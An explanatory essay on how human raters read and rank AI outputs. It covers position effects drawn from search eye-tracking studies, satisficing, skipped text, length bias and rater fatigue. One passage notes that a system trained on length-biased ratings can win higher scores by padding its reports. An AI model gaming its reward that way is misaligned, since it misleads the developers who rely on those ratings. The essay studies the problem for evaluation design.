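| Task | More accurate display | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two sets of outputs is more varied | Graph | 12 points |
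| Answer questions about one set of 20 outputs | List | 6 points |
| Identify specific differences between two sets of 20 | List | 10 points |

Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the graph and the list in any of the three tasks. In all three, participants said the graph gave them a better sense of the range of outputs, even in the two where they did better with the list. List users complained about scrolling and having to remember what they had read 20 lines earlier, but they were still more accurate on the details. A rater looking for the memo that omits a notice clause is doing something much closer to the last task in the table than the first.

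Most of the texts in these experiments were short. Even in separate case studies, where Gero and colleagues let people bring their own material, the longest outputs were about 500 words. Matching passages automatically could save far more effort on forty-page reports, but it also gives readers more reason to skip text. One student reported not finishing sentences that the system highlighted as similar to earlier ones. Another participant, who was studying trademark disputes, read the similar sentences closely because a single adjective could change the legal argument. A system that matches sentences by shared words would probably use the same color for a sentence setting a 30-day notice period in one memo and a sentence setting a 60-day period in another.

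## Position effects, from search results to AI responses

Readers who skip text are more likely to miss what comes low on a page or late in a list, and an output can lose for that reason alone. A *position effect* is a change in attention or verdict caused by where an output appears or when someone reads it. For example, a rater might rank memo D fourth because they opened it last, when they would have ranked it second if they had opened it first.

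The most detailed evidence on where people look in a list comes from web search. Search results are very unlike research reports, but the experiments separate two causes of position effects that can't be told apart from a finished ranking alone. People may not look at the later items, or they may look at them and judge them more harshly.

### Ten results and one click

*Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search* (Granka, Joachims and Gay, 2004) reported the first results from a series of experiments at Cornell University. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) gives the fullest account. The researchers asked 34 undergraduates to answer ten questions using Google and got usable eye recordings from 29 of them. For five questions, the students had to find a particular web page, such as the homepage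 of a statistician named Michael Jordan. For the other five, they had to find a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The students wrote their own queries and could follow any link.

An eye tracker recorded each *fixation*, a moment of about a quarter of a second when the gaze rests on one spot. The researchers counted a result as viewed if at least one fixation landed on its entry (a title, a short extract and an address), so a "viewed" result may have received only a glance.

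Students looked at the first two results almost immediately and about equally often, then less and less at the ones below. Only five or six results fitted on the screen without scrolling. Those further down got much less attention, but the sixth to the tenth got roughly equal amounts, presumably because students who scrolled looked at most of the results that appeared.

Before clicking a result, students mostly looked at the results above it and not much at those below. The table shows the share of clicks on the first, third and fifth results before which students looked at each of the top six.

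| Result viewed | Before a click on the first | Before a click on the third | Before a click on the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 74% | 55% |
| Second | 57% | 83% | 64% |
| Third | 30% | 96% | 82% |
| Fourth | 17% | 48% | 64% |
| Fifth | 9% | 22% | 100% |
| Sixth | 4% | 9% | 18% |

The tracker missed some looks. It recorded a look at the first result for only 91% of the clicks on that result, and nobody clicks on the first result without seeing it. The last column appears to be based on only 11 clicks. Even so, most students who chose the first result had not looked at the third, and 43% of the time the tracker recorded no look at the second.

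This is a sensible way to search, because if the first page answers the question, the other nine don't matter. But a rater who worked like this would be guessing at most of the places in the ranking.

### Attention and trust

Students clicked on the first result far more often than on the second, although they looked at the two about equally. Google may have put the better result first, or students may have preferred the first result because Google had put it there. To find out, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they secretly changed the order of the results.

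The researchers recruited 22 more students and got usable recordings from 16. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), the first paper on both experiments, reports that six of these students saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse. When asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything.

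Students did notice quality, since those in the reversed group looked further down the page and clicked results at an average position of 4.03, compared with 2.66 in the normal group. But they didn't fully make up for the bad order. The entries they clicked were still worse on average than those the normal group clicked, according to separate judges who had ranked the entries by how promising they looked.

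The swapped order tests trust most directly. The table below combines the normal and swapped groups and counts the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Entry the judges preferred | Student clicked only the first | Student clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 |
| The second | 15 | 9 |

Students almost always chose the better entry when it came first, but when it came second, they chose the worse one in 15 of 24 cases. In 2005 Joachims and colleagues concluded that users have substantial trust in the search engine. Two years later they called this a conjecture, but kept the firmer conclusion that position itself influences clicks. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, who include much of the same team, describes the same pattern. Students looked harder when the order was worse, but did not do as well.

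The test assumes that students had seen both entries, but in the first experiment many clicks on the top result came without a recorded look at the second. Students may have made some of the 15 wrong choices without seeing the better entry. Trust in the order could still be the root cause, since it gives students less reason to look further. The clicks in the second table also come from only about a dozen students, so they are weaker evidence than 60 independent choices would be.

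Glick and colleagues found that a result's rank affects clicks partly because it determines who sees the result, but mainly because users rely on the search engine's reputation in place of the individual website's. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated Pan and colleagues' experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany and found that they deferred less to the order of results than the original participants had. Google's top result drew about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, about 55% in second place and about 50% at the bottom of the page. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had far more influence on what they clicked.

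Students in the reversed group, who had the best result at the bottom, spent 37.6 seconds on each results page, compared with 16.5 seconds in the normal group. Most participants studied library and information science or a related subject, so they were probably better searchers than average. After each search, they also rated the relevance of the results themselves. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but people may rate a result more highly because they have just chosen it, which would exaggerate the influence of relevance.

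### The examination model

Search researchers often describe the role of attention with a simple formula, the *examination model*:

P(click at position i) = P(examined at position i) × P(judged relevant)

Suppose 90% of searchers look at the first position and 30% look at the fifth, and 40% of those who look at a page's entry find it relevant enough to click. In first position, the page gets clicks from 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of searchers, and in fifth, from 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. A better page, which 60% of viewers would click, gets clicks from only 18% of searchers in fifth position, half as many as the weaker page gets in first. A search company that knows the viewing rates can correct for this by dividing the better page's 18% click rate by the 30% viewing rate, which gives 60%.

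The model leaves out trust, because it assumes that viewers judge an entry's relevance the same way wherever it appears. Suppose instead that 50% of viewers would click an entry at the top and only 30% would click the same entry in fifth position. The click rates become 45% and 9%. The same rates could arise without trust if 50% of viewers clicked the entry in either position but only 18% of searchers looked at the fifth. Click rates are the product of the probability of looking and the probability of clicking after looking, so separating the two requires eye tracking or an experiment that makes people look.

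Gollapudi and Panigrahy (2010), in *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias*, argue that the viewing rates also depend on what people want. Someone who types "cnn" wants one site and expects it near the top, while someone who types "voice recognition" may want several good pages and will look further down. They also acknowledge that people may stop looking once they have seen a good result, in which case the viewing rate at the fifth position depends on the quality of the first four results.

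The *cascade model*, which Gollapudi and Panigrahy also describe, incorporates this. A searcher reads from the top, clicks on the first entry that seems relevant, and stops. If three entries each have a 40% chance of seeming relevant, the first gets clicks from 40% of searchers, the second from 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, and the third from 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 14%. The first gets almost three times as many clicks as the third, even though the entries are equally good and nobody trusts the order.

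### Clicks without higher ratings

A later set of experiments comes close to separating the two probabilities. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2023), in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, showed 3,196 people an imitation search page with ten results for a question about Covid-19. They shuffled the accurate results for each participant, so a high position did not indicate higher quality. Participants had to scroll to the bottom of the page before continuing. They clicked the result they would use to answer the question, then rated the trustworthiness of one or more results on a five-point scale.

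The odds of a click fell by about 16% with each step down the page, so nine steps down they were about a fifth (0.84⁹) of the odds at the top. Trustworthiness ratings, however, did not vary with position. Participants rated results they had clicked higher, by 0.69 points on average, regardless of position.

The simplest reading is that order affected which results people considered, but not how they judged those results. At the rating stage, the page highlighted one result and grayed out the rest, so participants nearly had to pay attention to it. Most results also came from reliable medical sources or agreed with them, so it was reasonable to click on an early one and move on.

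This is compatible with the Cornell findings on trust. Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked whether the information or its source was trustworthy, while Joachims and colleagues meant trust in Google's ability to put the most useful page first. A searcher can think two medical sites are equally honest and still expect the higher one to answer the question better. But the experiments suggest that people judge items more evenly when they have to rate each one separately. InstructGPT's raters did this when they scored each output before ranking the set, although a rater can score an output after reading only a third of it.

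### Two AI responses

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded how people read chatbot answers at home. Their dataset covers 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers picked topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions on each. In some tasks they saw one answer at a time, and in others two models' answers side by side, from which they chose the better one. Software recorded their mouse position and their gaze, estimated from webcam video, about ten times a second.

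On average, people paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They soon reached the end of short answers and reread them, but with long ones they spent more of their time near the beginning and moved on more slowly. Their attention centered on the opening words of the answer on the right, and on the end of the first line and the start of the next few in the answer on the left. A webcam can only roughly locate a gaze within a line of text, so this difference is less credible than the general preference for early text.

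People also got through the left answer faster than the right. The study's curves plot progress against the share of the session that had passed, so part of the difference could come from people starting on the left. They may also have slowed down on the right because they began comparing the answers there. Reading one side faster does not necessarily make people prefer the other, and Brown and colleagues found no left-right bias in the programming hints that educators in their study chose.

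These averages describe few readers. Individual reading paths went back and forth and differed sharply. Some people read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and returned to earlier text, and some barely read the answer. The share of paid workers who barely read is probably higher than the dataset suggests, because Chang and colleagues removed 24 of the original 83 workers after checks that included how much of the text they had looked at.

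A program that used gaze and mouse records predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for programs that used only the text. The further workers read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it, though the effect leveled off. Chang and colleagues say this is because people finish answers they like. Reading further could also cause the preference, since someone who stops early misses any strengths that come later.

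In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a more precise eye tracker in a laboratory. Their 24 participants, all with at least a master's degree, each judged two responses per request for about 30 requests. They read and rated one response, then the other, then chose between them, so the responses were never side by side. The responses averaged 58 words, which takes about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary rate.

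Participants made no recorded fixation on about half of the words. They may still have read those words, because practiced readers often take in short words without looking straight at them, so a fixation count is a weak measure of understanding. Participants also spent slightly longer per word on the responses that earlier annotators had rejected, whereas workers in the study by Chang and colleagues tended to spend more time on the answers they liked. These results are compatible, since the first concerns time per word and the second concerns whole answers, but together they show that a long look can't be treated as a sign of approval.

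Both of these gaze datasets include at most two responses per comparison. How a rater's attention moves across four or more long reports must therefore be inferred from shorter texts and smaller sets.

### Which position wins

It is easier to predict that position will affect people's choices than to predict which position they will favor. Search users favor the first result, but annotators in one large set of AI response comparisons slightly favored the second. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues released judgments from annotators who scored two responses separately and then said which was better. Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, while the rest averaged out to no preference. Most of the gap of 5.1 percentage points came from tasks in which the annotators found one response only slightly better.

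Wang and colleagues offer two explanations: the response that annotators read later may have made a stronger impression, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness scores show almost the same gap, with Response 2 ahead in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. That gap could appear because the second responses were better or because reading order had already affected the scores, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Giving the same pairs to different annotators in both orders would distinguish between the two.

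Survey researchers have a theory about when people favor early options and when they favor late ones. In a 1987 article, Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin used answers from the General Social Survey, a large American survey, in which people chose the most important qualities for a child from a list on a card. Some respondents saw the list in reverse order. Respondents chose qualities more often when they appeared near the top of the card, and the effect was stronger among those with less education and smaller vocabularies. Krosnick and Alwin argued that people reading a list think harder about the first options and may settle for one of them. They expected the last options to have the advantage when an interviewer reads the list aloud, because those are freshest in mind.

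A rater comparing four long reports is in both situations at once. All four are on the screen, like the options on a card, but the rater can read only one at a time, as if hearing them read aloud. The rater may read the first report most carefully and remember the last one best. The rater could prefer either, and the reports in the middle may do worst, although none of these studies tests that.

### From a list of links to a set of reports

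Three differences limit how far the search experiments apply to raters. The first is that AI reports are much longer than search entries. A searcher can read most of an entry in a one-second glance, while a rater can look at every report on the screen without reading much of any of them. For long outputs, a passage's position within its own report may matter more than the report's position on the screen. If four reports are shown in adjacent columns, the rater sees all four openings at once and has to scroll to see anything else. The drop in attention that Joachims and colleagues found at the bottom of the screen would then apply to every report below its first few paragraphs.

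The second difference is that Google's users had good reason to trust its order, which was usually right, while raters who know the order is random do not. Trust should therefore affect raters less, unless the software marks one output as recommended or labels it with a familiar model's name.

Third, a searcher needs one good page, while a ranking requires a verdict on every output. In the Cornell experiments, the judges had a task more like a rater's than the students did. They saw the entries from each results page in shuffled order and had to enter a number beside every one, with ties allowed. When two judges both had a preference between two entries, they agreed 89.5% of the time. In the second experiment, the judges ordered larger sets, drawn from all of a student's searches on one question, and agreed 82.5% of the time. Requiring a number for every item keeps people from stopping at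 the first good one. That may be enough when entries are a few lines long, but it doesn't ensure that raters read 3,000-word reports carefully before ranking them.

The finding that attention depends on what came before probably does carry over. Students looked further down the page when the top search results were poor. A rater who starts with an excellent report may give the next three less time, while one who starts with a bad report may read the rest more carefully. Two raters could then give the same output different amounts of attention, even if it appeared in the same position for both.

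### What shuffling fixes

The usual remedy for position effects is to shuffle the order of the outputs. Suppose outputs A and B are equally good, but raters choose whichever is on the left 55% of the time. If A is always on the left, it wins 55% of comparisons and looks better than B. If each rater gets a random order, A is on the left about half the time, so the advantage cancels out and A wins about 50%.

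Shuffling the outputs only offsets position effects if the order varies between raters or tasks. Shuffling once and showing everyone the same order gives the advantage to a randomly chosen output. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, but nine rotated orders are enough to put each output in each position equally often.

Shuffling the order of responses removes position bias from an average over many comparisons because the errors cancel out. Each rater in the example is still swayed by position. Shuffling is therefore good enough for estimating which of two models people prefer over thousands of requests, but it doesn't help a programmer who chooses once between four code changes and sees them in one order.

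It also can't supply a reading that never took place. Suppose a rater reads only the first two of four reports carefully. With a random order, each report gets a careful reading from half of the raters on average, which is fair. But each rater has carefully compared only one of the six possible pairs. With three raters, the chance that at least one of them has read a given pair carefully is

1 − (5/6)³ = 0.42

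so most of the pairwise verdicts in such a dataset would involve at least one report that no rater had properly compared with the other. Projects that pay experts for an hour of reading can rarely afford many more raters than that.

Text that raters skip in every position is a worse problem. Take the lease memo with the confident opening and the invented court decision on page nine, and compare it with a sound one. Suppose that 90% of the raters who reach page nine prefer the sound memo, while 70% of those who stop earlier prefer the other. If 30% of raters get that far, the sound memo wins

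0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 48%

of the comparisons and narrowly loses. Shuffling makes no difference, because page nine comes after page eight whether the memo is on the left or the right. Adding raters only makes the wrong answer look more certain. If 60% of raters reached page nine, the sound memo would win 66%. In the same way, shuffling the order of tasks within a long session spreads tired readings evenly across the outputs without making them any less tired.

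Search researchers partly worked around unread results by drawing conclusions only about results that people had probably seen. If a student skipped the first two results and clicked on the third, Joachims and colleagues inferred that the student preferred the third to the first two, but inferred nothing about the seven below. Preferences inferred this way from the first experiment matched the judges' 80.8% of the time, not far below the 89.5% agreement between judges. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) tested a search engine that used similar rules to learn from clicks. The clicks came from simulated searchers whose patience and trust in the order could be set separately. The engine still improved when the searchers strongly favored high positions, and when most of them looked at only the top few results.

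Software for ranking AI outputs could borrow the idea by recording how far a rater scrolled in each output and discarding comparisons where they barely scrolled through one of the two. This would not require a camera, because Chang and colleagues found that the mouse followed the gaze closely in medium and long answers, where people had to move it to scroll. A scrolling record can show that page nine never appeared on the screen, but not whether a rater who scrolled past it read the citation there.

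## Stopping before everything has been read

A rater who puts down a ten-page memo at page six may have decided that it is good enough. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". It means taking the first option that meets some standard, instead of optimizing, which requires looking at every option and taking the best. Simon thought that economic theories greatly overstated how much information and computing power people have, and that most real choices look more like satisficing.

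A reader's standard can change during the search. After three bad attempts, a programmer who started by wanting a code change that passes every test may accept one that passes most of them.

Satisficing is often sensible. The programmer needs one fix that works, and if the first attempt passes the tests and reads well, half an hour spent on the other three may gain very little. Satisficing doesn't work for a ranking, which has to include every output.

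### Less care, or no comparison at all

In 1991 Krosnick applied Simon's idea to survey answers, and in *Survey Research* (1999) he restated the theory and reviewed the evidence for it. Answering a question well takes four steps: understanding it, searching memory, combining what comes to mind into a judgment, and choosing a response. In *weak satisficing*, people go through all four steps with less care. In *strong satisficing*, they skip the search and the judgment, and either give an answer that looks defensible, such as the midpoint of a scale, or pick one at random.

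The distinction between weak and strong satisficing still applies to raters, although they search documents more than memory. Weak satisficing would mean reading all four memos quickly and weighing them loosely. Strong satisficing would mean ranking them without really comparing them, perhaps by leaving them in the order they appeared in. A developer can still learn something about the memos from a ranking based on a hasty reading, but an arbitrary ranking only adds noise.

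According to Krosnick, people satisfice more when a task is harder, and less when they have more ability or motivation. Long outputs make the task harder. Legal training makes a rater better able to judge a lease memo, and a lawyer who must send the chosen memo to a client is presumably more motivated than someone paid a fixed sum per verdict.

The survey evidence linking satisficing to ability is the strongest. If satisficing causes people to favor options because of their position in a list, position effects should be larger among people who are more likely to satisfice. Krosnick cites several studies that, like his work with Alwin, found larger effects among people with weaker cognitive skills. He also cites one from 1927 in which the effects grew as questions became harder and respondents got tired. The evidence on question length is mixed. A 1988 study he co-wrote did not find larger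 effects among people who cared less about the topic, which counts against the motivation part of the theory.

A later test supports all three parts. *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions* (Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu, 2017) examined how often people round the amounts they report in surveys. Rounding was more common on harder questions and among people with less ability or motivation, and less common when people consulted their records, which made the task easier. Survey respondents have no long text to read, though, so these results are little help in estimating how much more raters would satisfice with a forty-page report.

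### How many outputs a rater opens

Suppose a rater opens four outputs in order, looking for a good one, and each has a 40% chance of seeming good enough to end the search. The rater opens the second output 60% of the time, the third 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and the fourth

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%

of the time. This is the cascade model from web search, with reports instead of links.

On average, this rater opens 2.2 outputs in a set of four and only 2.5 in a set of nine. If the best output is equally likely to be in any position, the rater opens it 54% of the time in a set of four and 27% in a set of nine.

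The results depend heavily on how easily an output satisfies the rater.

| Chance that an output seems good enough | Rater opens the fourth | Average opened out of four | Average opened out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 21.6% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.8% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

AI systems move down this table as they improve, unless people raise their standards at the same pace. A rater who finds most outputs acceptable will rarely open the third, even if it is much better than the first. Krosnick suggests that people also stop early because they tend to look for reasons to accept each option they consider, and they soon find a reason when every option is reasonable. Most outputs from a current AI system look reasonable at first.

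The model assumes the outputs are independent, but they usually aren't. Four attempts by one system at the same request may all be good or all be bad, so a rater might stop after the first output on an easy request and open all four on a hard one.

Requiring a full ranking prevents this kind of stopping, but a rater can still open all four outputs, skim some of them to save time, and give the developer a complete ranking. If a rater has a 10% chance of making up their mind and stopping at the end of each page, they reach page nine of a memo 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. If they decide about each of the four memos separately, they reach page nine in all four only about 3% of the time.

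### What raters skip

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded which words people read while they compared two chatbot responses. They call the resulting dataset PreferRead. It contains 1,000 pairs of responses, taken from an existing collection of conversations, with verdicts from three raters on each pair. The 300 raters, whom the researchers recruited online, judged ten pairs each.

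All the text was blurred, and raters moved the mouse over it to reveal a little at a time. The software counted a word as read if the pointer stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. The responses averaged about 140 words. After the researchers left out the longest 10% of items, the longest response had 338 words, which takes less than a minute and a half to read at an ordinary rate.

Even so, raters often decided without finishing both responses. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more as they neared the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognize the weaker response early and see no need to finish it. But skipping words could also have led raters to reject a response, and the same is true of the gaze records that Chang and colleagues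 collected.

Raters returned to the request or to one of the responses in 54% of trials. In 38% of trials they reread the response they eventually chose, and in 25% they reread the one they rejected. When they reread anything, they usually finished with their chosen response, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check. This check is limited because someone who rereads memo A, which they already prefer, won't discover that memo C also covers the notice clause.

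The researchers also compared pairs of raters who had reached the same verdict with pairs who had not.

| Average | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |
| Time per word | 315 milliseconds | 338 milliseconds |
| Moves between the request and the responses | 2.42 | 2.56 |

The difference in the share of words read could easily be due to chance. The other two differences are statistically significant, though small. Raters who agreed were also more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, which de Langis and colleagues call looping.

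Rereading may improve judgment, or conscientious people may both reread more and judge better. Looping probably means that the rater found the choice difficult. If so, telling raters not to loop would hide the difficulty without making the choice easier. Software could instead flag those comparisons for another opinion.

Agreement was low overall. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.25, and raters matched the label in the original dataset 59% of the time. Some people in a pilot study complained that uncovering text with the mouse slowed them down, and this extra effort may have made raters skip more than they otherwise would.

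### When skimming is efficient

de Langis and colleagues take the nearly equal shares of words read as evidence that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the verdicts. That is plausible for short chatbot responses. One response in the paper, to a question about flavorings for beef patties, ends by hoping that this helps and offering more recipes. A reader who skips that ending loses nothing. Gero and colleagues likewise treat skimming as a skill, in which the reader chooses what to look at and pays close attention to it.

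Stopping early could still do some harm even though the averages are equal. In an easy pair, raters can stop early and agree because one response is plainly worse. Careless raters also stop early, but they agree less because they are partly guessing. These effects could offset each other, leaving a difference close to zero. Raters who agree may also have all skipped the same error. A better test would use pairs in which the last paragraph determines which response is right. As a practical remedy, de Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of the responses.

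Stopping early changes a verdict only if the unread text contains something that would reverse it. Suppose a rater who reads only the first half of each memo picks the better one in 90% of pairs, in half the time. That could be worthwhile for a developer collecting thousands of comparisons, because the same budget would produce twice as many verdicts.

But the remaining 10% are the memos that start well and go wrong later, such as the one with the invented court decision on page nine. If raters consistently miss late errors, training on their ratings will do little to make the reward model penalize those errors. The pairs containing these memos may be the only ones that matter to someone checking whether a system makes rare but serious mistakes.

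Long outputs also differ in where the important parts appear. A chatbot's closing sentences are often just polite, but readers may learn near the end of a research report that its main figure comes from a single small survey, and a dangerous line in a code change can be anywhere.

### When finding an error creates work

PreferRead shows what people skip but does not test why. Two experiments on other tasks come closer to the causes that Krosnick proposed.

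*Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) studied 73 annotators who wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, with instructions to make them challenging. The researchers looked for signs of shortcuts, such as spending little time, copying words from the passage, or taking the answer from its first or last sentence. Annotators who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer.

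One of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds on each passage and still answered 80% of the questions. The shortcuts also affected the models trained on the questions. A model trained on work by the third of annotators most prone to shortcuts overall got 83.4% of the remaining questions right, compared with an average of 86.9% for the same amount of work from randomly chosen annotators.

Annotators did not take noticeably more shortcuts with longer passages, although Krosnick's theory suggests that they should if length makes the task harder. But the longest passages were only 250 words long, about a minute's reading. Writing a question also differs from comparing two outputs, so the study is mainly useful as an early demonstration that a model can learn annotators' habits.

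In the newer experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied how much work people had to do after finding an error. They asked 2,784 people to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. About half also had to enter the right value for any figure they marked as incorrect, which made accepting a figure less work than rejecting it.

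The people who had to supply corrections missed more errors, as expected, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% compared with 66%, but the two groups were about equally accurate in an analysis that adjusted for attitudes to AI, demographics and time spent. The extra work seems to have affected the kind of mistakes people made more than the number.

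That trade is harmless only if both mistakes are about equally serious. A lawyer who wrongly doubts a real court decision loses a few minutes looking it up, while one who trusts an invented decision may lose the client's case. A rating form that asks for a written explanation only when the rater reports a serious error could discourage such reports in the same way. One remedy is to require an explanation for every verdict. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each suggestion is correct and another group make the corrections.

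Offering half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference to accuracy. They may have been trying hard already, or the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. People with more favorable attitudes to AI also missed more errors. More motivation would probably do little to help raters catch mistakes they lack the knowledge to recognize, even if they read carefully.

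### Length and formatting as substitutes for reading

A rater who hasn't read enough to compare two reports still has to choose one. Length is an easy guide because the rater can see it without reading. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters tended to think longer summaries were better. Model judges also favored longer summaries in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), where the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the comparisons with a clear winner. The winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

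Preferring the longer output is not always a mistake, since it may contain more useful information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis that attributes model judges' preference for longer responses mostly to the information those responses add. It is hard to distinguish a preference for information from a preference for length itself.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates a preference for length from a preference for content with two tests on model judges, which would also work on people. In the first, the judge chooses between a response and a longer version that is no better. In the second, it chooses between a complete response and a shortened one that leaves something out. A model that judges only by length would pick the longer text in both tests, while one that judges by content would pick it only in the second. Three of the four models favored the padded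 version in the first test, and the fourth, Claude, slightly favored the original. In the second test, all four chose the complete response at least 88% of the time.

Length probably matters most when the choice is close. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested model judges on pairs of spoken responses with equal ratings, and all of them preferred the longer one. The bias hardly changed the overall ranking of the systems, because only about 20% of the pairs were ties and no system benefited more than the others. But many more pairs may seem close to a person rating long reports, because someone who has only skimmed two reports can't tell them apart.

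Length can also count against an output. The teachers who compared programming hints for Brown and colleagues preferred fairly short ones. Reward models also differ in how length affects their choices. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several of them on pairs of right and wrong answers to school math problems. One built on DeBERTa, an older language model, chose the right answer 84% of the time when that answer was the wordier one, but only 50% when it was the more concise. For a newer one built on Llama, the figures were 56% and 81%. Correcting every judge for a preference for long answers would therefore make some of them worse.

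Suppose the longer of two research reports is better 65% of the time. Two raters who always choose the longer one will be right 65% of the time and will always agree, with a kappa of 1 if the longer report appears equally often on each side. Their agreement may make the data look excellent even though 35% of their choices are wrong. If the developer trains a system on these choices, the system can earn higher scores by padding its reports, which makes length a worse guide to quality than it was when the raters made their choices.

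Formatting could work the same way, since headings, tables and a long list of sources are visible at a glance, but there is less direct evidence for this. Chang and colleagues randomly instructed the models in some conversations to answer in bullet points, but including this information did not help their program predict which answer people would prefer. The dataset was small and covered only one kind of formatting, so an effect on preferences is still possible. Formatting can also be part of the quality that raters are supposed to judge, as it was for the experts in GDPval. To separate it from content, evaluators can show all the outputs in the same plain layout and have raters judge the presentation afterwards.

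Researchers can also adjust the results statistically for length. A *length-controlled win rate* estimates how often a system would win if its responses were no longer than its opponent's. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, this adjustment brought the rankings from one automatic test closer to those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of responses. The adjustment can remove an average preference for longer text, but the developer still can't learn from it which reports the raters would have preferred if they had read them to the end.

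## Fatigue over a session

*Fatigue* means that earlier work in a session has made a rater's judgment worse. For example, a rater who reads every memo to the end at nine in the morning may skim similar memos at four in the afternoon. Three other changes can occur over the same hours and are easy to confuse with fatigue. Raters get better with practice, but they may also get bored and try less, even if they could still do the task well. Their standards can also drift, so that a memo they would have scored 4 in the morning gets a 3 in the afternoon, although they read it just as closely.

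| Change | Speed | Agreement with other raters | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Faster | Rises | Often harsher, because the rater spots more faults |
| Fatigue | Faster or slower | Falls, unless everyone uses the same shortcut | Moves toward the verdict that takes least effort |
| Boredom | Faster | Falls, but recovers when the task changes | No particular direction |
| Drift | Little change | Falls for scores, less for rankings | Gradually harsher or more lenient |

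Speed is the easiest of these to record and the least informative. The educators who compared programming hints went from about 75 seconds per choice to about 20, which practice, fatigue or boredom could explain. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that a tired person may speed up by gathering less information, or slow down because each piece takes longer to absorb.

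### Parole decisions before and after meals

The best-known evidence for fatigue in serious decisions comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65%.

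Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges, so they chose the easier answer, which was to refuse and leave things as they were. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and favorable rulings 7.4, and written refusals were about half as long as written favorable rulings. All eight judges were more favorable at the start of a session than at the end. But the researchers had no measure of how tired the judges were, and because every break was for a meal, they couldn't separate the effect of rest from that of food.

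The order of the cases may not have been random either. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported in 2011 that prisoners without lawyers usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger's team replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for legal representation. According to Glöckner's *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), they did not say whether the decline was as steep after that adjustment.

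Glöckner also used simulations to show that a perfectly consistent judge could produce a similar curve. Suppose a judge has five minutes left before lunch and postpones any case that looks too long. Favorable rulings take longer, so in the simulation only 12% of them would fit into five minutes, compared with 46% of refusals. Favorable rulings made up 36% of all cases, but among those the judge would still start, they make up only

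(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%

The longer cases move to the start of the next session, where they raise the favorable rate above 36%, but the judge is no harsher than before.

This explanation requires judges to guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the amount of paperwork. Danziger's team says that judges knew no details of upcoming cases. When Glöckner simulated judges with no foresight, the decline disappeared. A smaller decline, of roughly 15%, returned when he let each ruling depend slightly on the one before and dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had done. His objection can therefore explain most of the decline only if judges had some idea of how long the next case would take.

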